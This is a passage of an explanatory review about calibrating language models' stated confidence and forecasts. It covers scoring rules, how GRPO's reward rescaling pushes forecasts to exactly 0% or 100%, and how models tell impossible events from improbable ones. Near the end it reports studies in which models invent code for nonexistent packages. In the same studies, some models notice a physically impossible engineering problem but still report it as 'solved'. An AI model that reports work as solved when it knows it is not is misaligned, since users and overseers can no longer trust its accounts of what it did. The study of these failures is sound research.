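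They also compared proper rules that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. One gives a score of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 50%, reporting 70% instead lowers the average score by 0.055, while reporting 30% lowers it by 0.032. In general, models trained with rules that penalise overconfidence more were less overconfident than those trained with rules that penalise underconfidence more.

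This rule also treats the two ends of the scale differently. A report of 0 scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the rule needs no clip at that end. On a ten-point scale, 0 is the best report when the chance that the answer is right is below about 5.1%. But full confidence in a wrong answer brings an infinite penalty, so reporting full confidence is too risky for a model unless developers add a clip.

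### Asking for a minimum level of confidence

Another approach lets the user choose how sure the model must be before it answers. If the user sets a target of t, a right answer scores 1, not answering scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%, and it becomes infinite at 100%.

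An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved much the same whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to GRPO, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half decline to answer. After the division, the wrong responses get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9, so the model can't learn what the target means.

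Leaving out the division fixed this but let the largest penalties dominate training. Clipping the penalties would have changed the meaning of the target. With a cap of 9, for example, a model asked for 99% confidence would do best to answer whenever it was more than 90% sure. The researchers instead multiplied all the rewards for a target t by a power of (1 − t), and gradually raised that power from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the confidence above which the model does best to answer stays the same.

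The method worked on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, below the 90% target.

The rescaled reward cannot train a model to a target of 100%, because a right answer would then earn zero and the model would gain nothing by answering. He and colleagues trained with targets up to 90% and tested up to 95%.

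A model can use a coarser confidence scale than its developers intended. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a comparison model trained with RLCR reported only tenths, such as 0.1 or 0.2, although the prompt allowed more decimal places. If a model uses only tenths, the Brier rule favours reporting 0 whenever its confidence is below 5%.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied fine-tuning) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three models for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even most wrong answers had high stated confidence.

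As with any other option, the push on a confidence number's logit is proportional to the number's probability, so rare numbers change slowly. Suppose a model nearly always reports 95% and writes "0" once in a thousand responses. For a wrong answer, "0" would score about 0.9 better under the Brier rule, but the push on its logit would be only 0.0009. A model can therefore take a very long time to learn to report zero, even when the scoring rule favours it. An entropy bonus would make rare numbers more likely whether or not they were accurate.

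Wang and colleagues instead added a round of fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a question 40% of the time, its right answers had a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each target so that the training covered the whole confidence scale. They trained the model's reasoning only on right answers, to avoid teaching it mistakes.

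They tested this on Qwen3-8B with several confidence rewards, including RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. The figures average eight mathematics tests and eight general ones:

| Training | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | General, ECE | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
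| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |

Both rewards again improved calibration, but the ECEs stayed well above the 0.02 and 0.03 from the original experiments. The new tests covered many more kinds of question, and the model had trained only on mathematics.

A finer confidence scale reduced calibration error once the model had been trained to use it. With CalibSFT and RLCR, ECE on the mathematics tests was 0.159 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", 0.141 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.086 with steps of one percentage point.

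In fine-tuning, a wrong answer has a target of exactly 0 if all 50 responses to its question were wrong. But a model that solves a question 2% of the time still has about a 36% chance of failing all 50 times. The number of samples therefore limits how well this training can separate an impossible answer from an unlikely one.

### Learning from the spread of answers

A single right or wrong result is weak evidence of whether 60% or 80% was the better confidence to report. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replaced that result with a more detailed target. They sampled several answers to each question and used a second program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then calculated an entropy from the similarities between these lists. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and ln K if there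 are K completely different answers.

This entropy describes variation in meaning between whole answers, unlike the token entropy discussed earlier. It isn't a probability, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts it into the chance that an answer is wrong, using questions with known answers. They then trained the model to report that chance with the reward:

1 − max(0.05, |report − target|)

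A reward based on the plain gap doesn't encourage exaggeration here because the target is already a probability. It would do so only if the target were a single result of 0 or 1.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on two sets of factual questions, and compared this reward with a Brier reward. Neither version trained the answers themselves. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, served as an unfamiliar test:

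| Model | Factual questions, ECE | Factual questions, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | GSM8K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration than the Brier reward, though the Brier reward ranked answers slightly better. The gap in calibration was especially large on GSM8K, where the Brier reward did not improve calibration. This result comes from one model and needs to be repeated on others.

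Like the semantic confidence described earlier, this target is misleading when a model consistently repeats a common error, because the target is then the same as for an answer the model always gets right.

It also can't teach a model to report that something is impossible. This kind of S-shaped curve never reaches 0 or 1, and the entropy can't exceed ln K, so the targets stay within a fixed range. The reward doesn't change for errors of up to five percentage points, so if the target is a 97% chance that an answer is wrong, the model gets the same reward for reporting 92%, 97% or 100%.

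## Forecasting models that answered exactly zero

A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward for honest reports, but a training algorithm can undo this by rescaling the rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to forecast events, as described in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

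The model trained on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, it read news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned about the question and wrote a probability between 0 and 1. Its reward was the Brier score, which favours honest forecasts. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes would have taught it the outcomes.

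After training with standard GRPO, the model was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron that day. It reasoned that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000, although it was writing three decimal places and could have answered 0.001. Elsewhere it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Of its forecasts, 39.3% were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%.

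Turtel and colleagues then removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. A larger run used about 100,000 questions, most generated by software, and penalised gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and missing explanations. Its share of extreme forecasts was 13.1%, and many forecasts that had been close to zero were now above zero.

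The right share of such extreme forecasts depends on the questions. If forecasts were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 20% would be this extreme, so 7.9% could be too few. The stronger evidence against the division comes from the mathematics and experiments in which researchers knew the true probabilities.

### How rescaled rewards favour zero

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model makes four forecasts, two of 0% and two of 10%. The table shows each 0% forecast's advantage. Each 10% forecast has an advantage of the same magnitude with the opposite sign.

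| Outcome | How often | Reward for 0% | Reward for 10% | Advantage of 0%, no division | Advantage of 0%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 90% | 0 | −0.01 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event happens | 10% | −1 | −0.81 | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Without the division, forecasting 0% lowers the average score, because the loss is 19 times as large as the gain and the gain is only nine times as common. The division makes the loss and the gain equal in size, so training favours 0%.

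When a group contains only two different forecasts, the division preserves which one did better but not by how much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes this point about groups of two answers. The lower forecast does better whenever the event doesn't happen, so it wins more often if the event's chance is below 50%.

Larger and more varied groups keep some information about the size of errors, but the distortion remains. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the effect for yes-or-no questions, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended it to questions with several possible outcomes. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation is like training the model towards the wrong probabilities:

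target for outcome k ∝ true probability of k / σₖ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the forecasts would get if outcome k occurred. The software also adds a tiny constant to σₖ. In the example, σ is 0.095 if the event happens and 0.005 if it doesn't, so the target is about 0.6% instead of 10%.

The target also shifts as the model learns. Suppose the forecasts are close together, around a value q. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule, σ is then (1 − q)/q times as large if the event happens as if it doesn't. Putting this into the formula gives:

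target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast

An honest forecast of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the target is 1 to 81, or 1.2%. Once the forecasts reach 1.2%, the target falls to 1 to 729, or 0.14%. For any event with a chance below 50%, the target is lower than the current forecasts, however low they already are. For events with a chance above 50%, the same process pushes forecasts towards 100%. The effect is less predictable for questions with more than two outcomes, and Ye and colleagues show that the division can flatten a forecast instead of sharpening it.

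Turtel and colleagues used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 throughout. It did not prevent the zeros, probably because the division makes such a small bonus negligible, as in the earlier example of stated confidence. They also used a KL penalty. Because they reset its reference model to the current model at the start of each round, the penalty could slow the drift but not pull the model back to its original forecasts.

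### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on artificial data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random true probability, and drew the answers from those probabilities. Their miniature model had to pick a whole percentage from 1 to 99 for each category and was rewarded by the logarithmic score.

With standard GRPO, the model gave 1% to every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% to every category above it. Without the division, its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real laboratory experiments:

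| Test | Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial data | GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

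Both experiments excluded 0% and 100% from the scale, which put a floor under the stated probability. This kept forecasts from reaching the extremes but didn't make them accurate. Categories with true probabilities of 5% and 45% both ended with forecasts of 1%.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched a news archive before each forecast. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. With either the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward, the division made both scores progressively worse during training and left accuracy about the same. The forecasts became too extreme, as in the smaller experiments.

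Their logarithmic reward treated any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. Like the clip described earlier, this floor makes zero the best forecast for some possible events, here yes-or-no events with a chance of up to about 0.27%. The effect is far too small to explain forecasts of zero for events with a 10% or 40% chance.

The choice of scoring rule still matters when developers leave out the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper rules in this setting. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, while the one trained with the logarithmic score had the lowest ECE.

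### Results against o1 and the market

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 Polymarket questions. They chose forecast dates after the last training question had been settled, to prevent the models from learning about later events. They compared the models' forecasts with those of OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, and with the market price when each forecast was made. They scored an unreadable answer as a forecast of 50%.

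| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Lower is better in both columns. ReMax is another training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both trained models come from training on the larger set of questions. Both were clearly better calibrated than o1, but only the ReMax model's lead over o1 in Brier score was statistically significant. The market did much better than every model.

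In a simulation, the researchers also had the ReMax model bet against the market. It made a $52 profit on $433 of bets, nearly all of it from questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%. On questions where the market was highly confident, the model's bets did no better than chance. The test gives no evidence that the model could improve on the market's estimates for very unlikely events.

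### Models that hedge when the market is nearly certain

Models without special forecasting training can have the opposite problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, an ongoing test based on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. By October 2025 it covered 1,367 settled events, about three quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news sources and current market prices, then gave its own probabilities.

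For questions whose answer turned out to be yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout was the least confident and rarely gave a forecast near 100%, even when the market price was close to 100%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above market prices of 50% to 60%, but it also avoided probabilities near 100%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
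|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Kalshi price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All four models were better calibrated than the market on these questions, so giving less extreme forecasts than the market isn't necessarily a mistake. Llama 4 Scout did have a worse Brier score, though its less extreme forecasts may not be the only reason.

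The comparison also exaggerates the harm of caution because it includes only questions that ended in yes, where a higher forecast always scores better. When the market price is 99%, a model can hardly forecast higher, so almost any disagreement makes it look cautious. A fairer test would take every question priced at 99%, including those that ended in no, and count how often the event happened. If it happened 99% of the time, a forecast of 85% would have an average Brier score only 0.14², or about 0.02, worse than a forecast of 99%.

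### Caution or missing information

Missing information could explain part of the gap. Markets were more accurate than the models in the last hours before an event was settled, because traders react quickly to breaking news. A trader watching a match knows the score, while the model has only the articles a search program found. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made less than three hours before the outcome, but traders can also get news before the models do at other times.

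One problem with this explanation is that the models were given the market price, which already reflected what traders knew, and could have matched the market by copying it. A model without evidence to explain a high price may have reason to discount it, but the size of the discount depends on how much weight the model gives the market. The search results can't explain the differences between models either, since all of them received the same ones. Llama 4 Scout must have used the evidence differently from GPT-5, or started with less information.

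Yang and colleagues attribute the conservatism to the news sources, which may have introduced doubts. To test that, they would need to compare how extreme the same model's forecasts are when it is given only the price and when it is also given the news. They did find that forecasts made with the price alone were, on average, only slightly less accurate.

Another possibility is that models habitually use stock numbers. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Llama 4 Scout's most common confidence was 90, which was too high for the exam questions. The same number would be too low for an event that is almost certain. A model could therefore seem overconfident in one test and underconfident in another without changing how it reports confidence.

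### Pushing forecasts outward

If a system's forecasts are consistently too close to 50%, its developers can correct them afterwards. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = a · ln(old odds) + b

When b is zero and a is above one, every forecast moves away from 50%. This is the same as lowering the temperature of a distribution over two options. With a = √3, or about 1.73, the results are:

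| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 66.9% |
| 80% | 91.7% |
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 99.97% |

The correction can't turn a positive probability into zero, though rounding can. It also can't raise a forecast of exactly zero, because it leaves odds of zero unchanged.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) applied Platt scaling to the average of several forecasts and improved its Brier score. The largest gains were for forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Averaging can make a system too cautious. If several forecasters reach 80% from separate pieces of evidence, the combined evidence may justify 95%, but the average is still 80%.

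The same kind of correction failed on another system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which used a = √3 on averaged forecasts. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and the forecasts became less consistent. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but the squared error on this test rose by 61%. For example, forecasts of 60% and 30% add up to 90%, but after the correction they become 66.9% and 18.7%, which add up to 85.6%.

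A fixed correction therefore helps only if the forecasts are hedged by about the expected amount. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead fitted a and b to past forecasts, with an extra adjustment for each source of questions. According to the paper, its estimates of the benefit may be too optimistic because the fitting data could include other forecasts of the same event.

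### Limits on forecasts and errors in the outcomes

Some forecasting systems don't allow extreme answers. When Ye and colleagues tested BLF, a rival system, they followed its convention of keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 5% and 95%. This does little harm to the Brier score, but an impossible event gets the same forecast as one with a 5% chance.

Errors in the recorded outcomes provide another argument for limits. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point to mistaken and disputed decisions on Polymarket, and to an error rate of 1% to 5% in one set of questions that software had settled. Suppose a share η of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round. An event with true probability p then appears in the data as a yes with probability:

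η + (1 − 2η)p

If η, the share of outcomes recorded wrongly, is 1%, an impossible event appears to have happened 1% of the time, so a proper scoring rule trains the model to report 1%. The effect is the same as label smoothing with two options and a rate of 2η, except that the floor comes from mistakes in the data rather than a developer's choice.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how far from 0 and 100% a forecaster should stay under the logarithmic score when a fraction η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best lower limit is 2η/(1 + 2η), with a matching upper limit. The lower limit is about 2% for an error rate of 1%, and about 9% for an error rate of 5%. These limits improve the average score by only 0.0002 and 0.005, respectively. Without a limit, however, a forecast of exactly zero can receive an infinite penalty from a single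 wrongly recorded outcome.

A limit on the probabilities people can enter would affect training data differently. If a platform accepted nothing below 1%, a model trained to imitate its users' forecasts would be trained to answer 1% both for impossible events and for events with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Turtel and colleagues avoided that problem by training on outcomes instead of human forecasts. But an outcome records only whether something happened, so a single "no" doesn't show whether the event was impossible or merely unlikely.

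## Whether models tell the impossible from the improbable

A model can often learn from its training text which events are impossible and which are merely unlikely, because people write about why things cannot happen. It couldn't learn this from outcomes alone. A model can learn the difference and still give every sentence a positive probability.

For a model to output that an event is impossible, it must assign a high probability to the word "impossible" or another word that denies the event, but the probability of a sentence describing the event can be above zero. For example, when asked whether a person can bake a cake inside a freezer, a model might give "No" a probability of 99% as the first word of its reply. The same model might give "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" a probability of one in a trillion as the opening of a story. A probability floor keeps the probability of the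 story opening above zero and hardly limits how high the probability of "No" can be.

A model trained with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 can give "impossible" a probability of 90% even when it is the only correct next word, just as it can with the stated "95" in the earlier example. If the denial takes five such tokens, sampling without a cut-off produces it intact 59% of the time. Nearly all the failures contain a stray word rather than the opposite claim.

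Even a perfect predictor of text would give the freezer sentence some probability, because people write such sentences in fiction and jokes. People also have to mention the event to deny it, as in "Nobody has ever baked a cake inside a freezer."

### Baking a cake inside a sigh

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) studied how people and models treat events at the bottom of the probability scale. They wrote 70 openings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each four endings. One of the four is impossible, meaning it breaks a law of nature, and another is inconceivable, meaning it makes no literal sense in any world.

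A group of 149 people sorted the events into four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Category | Ending of "baking a cake inside" | Sorted as intended | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
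| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, yet people usually sorted the two kinds correctly, so they can't have been relying on a simple likelihood threshold. One explanation is that people recognize inconceivable events as type errors. A sigh is the wrong type of thing to hold a cake, just as the word "dog" is the wrong type of input for a square root function. A rating slider also has little room near zero, so people might rank the events more finely if asked to.

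Hu and colleagues then measured the probability that five models (three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters) assigned to each ending. They averaged −log p over the ending's tokens. In every model, the average rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Phrase frequency can't explain this order, because the inconceivable endings were the most common of the four types in ordinary text.

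The models' probabilities separated two categories that people's likelihood ratings did not. This is a good reason not to read a sentence's probability as the chance of the event it describes. People would give the same odds to a cake baked in a freezer and a cake baked in a sigh, but writers are more likely to use the first phrase.

A simpler model that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four categories. Hu and colleagues conclude that the neural networks had learned more than which words occur together. But the researchers added 0.1 to every count to avoid zeros, and this floor may account for part of the counting model's failure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, any token that never followed a context seen 100 times gets a probability of 0.1/3,300, or 1 in 33,000, whether that token would make the event unusual or absurd.

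Heavy label smoothing could blur a neural network's probabilities in the same way. Suppose that without smoothing an impossible ending had a probability of 1 in 100 million and an inconceivable one 1 in 10 billion. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model that exactly matched targets smoothed at 0.1 would give them probabilities of 7.90 and 7.81 in 10 million. The hundredfold difference would shrink to about 1%. Trained models often go below the theoretical floor, as they did in the translation experiments, so more of the difference might survive.

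The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, through ten stages of training, from 2 billion tokens to 2 trillion. The model first distinguished ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto", from the rest. It then came to distinguish probable from improbable events and impossible from inconceivable ones. It distinguished improbable from impossible events last. Young children also find that distinction hard, and often say that a merely unusual event could never happen.

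### A parking ticket from the brake

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested models on harder pairs of sentences, and the models did much worse. One such pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible because a brake can't give anything. A model passed if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

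They varied two other properties of the last word. Relatedness is how closely the word's meaning fits the rest of the sentence, and typicality is how usual the event would be. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", "doctor" is both related and typical. "Patient" is related but atypical, and "guest" is neither. Among the impossible endings, "medication" is related and "stamp" is not. The table gives the share of pairs of each kind that two models got right:

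| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| patient | medication | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| guest | stamp | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| guest | medication | 16.8% | 31.0% |

The models did well when relatedness and typicality favored the possible sentence. When the impossible word was the more closely related one, Gemma 2 9B was wrong five times out of six, far more often than if it had been guessing. In a statistical analysis of the individual sentences, relatedness and typicality each affected the results, even after allowing for how common the words were.

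Larger models were no better on the hardest pairs. None of the dozens of models tested got more than 43% of them right in English. The two Gemma 2 models scored below 20%, while their predecessors scored about 40%. The Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, never rose above chance on these pairs during training, although they improved on all the others.

This behaviour makes sense for a program that predicts text. A word related to the topic is usually a better guess than an unrelated one, and people rarely write about explorers who hand out parking tickets. Both endings also have very low probabilities. If "brake" has a probability of 3 in 10 million and "explorer" 1 in 10 million, the model fails the test, but a sampling cut-off would keep both words out of the output.

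### What the model represents internally

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues' improbable endings are mostly related to the topic, as snow is to chilling a drink, so relatedness seldom put the possible event at a disadvantage. Their main results are also averages over 70 items, which can come out in the right order even when many individual pairs do not. The word "impossible" also means different things in the two studies. By the standards of *Shades of Zero*, a brake that issues a ticket is closer to inconceivable than impossible, because a brake is not the type of thing that can issue one.

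Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside the models instead of in their output. They recorded activations at the final full stop of sentences from two categories and, as in the steering experiment on Gemma 3, calculated the average difference to get a direction, for example from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction.

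In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories. They also worked on the type of sentence Michaelov and colleagues used, for which sentence probability was systematically misleading. Results for smaller models were mixed.

The researchers then used either the directions or the sentence probabilities from Gemma 2 9B to predict how many people would call an event possible:

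| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probability hardly changes between five hours without sleep and five years without sleep, because the sentences differ by one ordinary word. The internal directions match people's judgements much more closely, though their figure of 25% for five years is still too high.

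Lepori and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that the models use this information. When they pushed Gemma 2 2B's activity towards "impossible", its likely continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" and "bottle of milk" to "new song" and "video game". A model can therefore distinguish impossible from improbable events internally even where it assigns the impossible sentence a higher probability, and it could use that distinction to answer a direct question.

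### Phrases as numbers

A model that recognises that an event is unlikely still has to choose a phrase for it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert each of 11 phrases into a number from 0 to 100, ten times. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

"Impossible" was one of three phrases with stable ratings, along with "even chance" and "certain". The models agreed on it almost perfectly and, like people, put it at the bottom of the scale. Ratings for "possible" varied the most, averaging about 51 for models and 37 for people.

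Between those points, the models' numbers were higher than people's. One way to see this is to add the averages for two opposite phrases, which would come to 100 if the phrases were exact complements:

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 |

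The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" averaged about five points higher than people's, but the difference was only about one point for "very unlikely" and "very likely". The shift was slightly larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for their opposites, though Petridis and colleagues call that difference suggestive at best. If a model describes a side effect as unlikely, a patient may picture a smaller risk than the model's number for that word.

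One small model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave inconsistent numbers for "impossible" when it had to explain its answer. Some replies put it near zero. Others gave 50%, citing a lack of context, and at least one reversed the scale and gave 90%.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points. Mistral 7B's differed by 27 points, more than the 25 points that a model would average by answering "50" every time. The test used whole numbers, so it can't show which phrase a model would choose for a chance of one in ten thousand. It also presented the phrases alone, although Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true.

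### Asking for something that can't exist

"Impossible" covers several different things, and models handle them differently. Erziev (2025), in *BSBench*, wrote 40 impossible requests and sorted them by what ruled them out:

- Logic or mathematics ruled out 30, such as drawing a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8.
- The laws of nature ruled out 8, such as naming an object that can travel from the Earth to the Sun in two seconds, when light takes over eight minutes.
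- Current technology ruled out 2, such as recovering an unusual piece of text from its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code designed to be irreversible.

All the models tested often failed to say clearly that a request was impossible. The set is small and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but larger and newer tests have found the same weakness in some models.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some broke a mathematical result, such as a request for lossless compression that shrinks every file. Others named a software package that doesn't exist but could, since anyone might publish one under that name tomorrow. Overall, the models invented an answer 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The rest of the replies were sound without being refusals, for example because they corrected a misspelled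 name. The table shows how often models of different sizes made something up:

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibility. They improved far less on invented names, where a model has to know what exists and can't work it out by reasoning. One request named an invented JavaScript package, "dotenv-vault-lite", which resembles real ones, and 16 of the 17 models wrote instructions for it.

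This pattern is similar to the one Michaelov and colleagues found. Models answer a request that fits its context, whether or not it can be satisfied. They also fabricated more often when the request sounded like routine work for internal documentation (64%) than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). Random sampling doesn't explain the fabrications, because all but one of the models ran at a temperature of zero. In about a fifth of the fabrications, the model warned that the task might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway.

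### Noticing the problem and reporting it solved

Physical impossibility allows more exact tests, because an engineer can calculate the limit. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was solvable and the other had a changed detail that made it physically impossible, such as a load heavy enough to collapse a beam. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed.

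Three of the 14 models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 between them, but pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved.

Yang and Wang (2026) examined this gap further in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They set loads on beams and speeds of spinning disks at known distances from the breaking point. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including some only 0.01% past the limit, and none of the 70 sound ones.

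Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it could calculate the collapse load accurately when asked for that alone. In one reply, where the load was 30% above the collapse point, it wrote that the load was past that point but still reported the problem as solved. The format may have encouraged this, since a single status covered all four requested quantities and three of them had valid answers even past collapse. The problems also left out one assumption about the beam's support, but Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20 when the researchers stated it.

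They then wrote new designs and asked the models only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected every impossible design and no sound ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same on the beams. Both models had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for full answers.

These models could detect that the design was impossible, but whether they reported it depended on the question. "Cannot solve" had a low probability after a request for four numbers, while "no" had a very high probability after a question about feasibility. None of these tests varied a probability floor, but a floor is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would be the same under both prompts.

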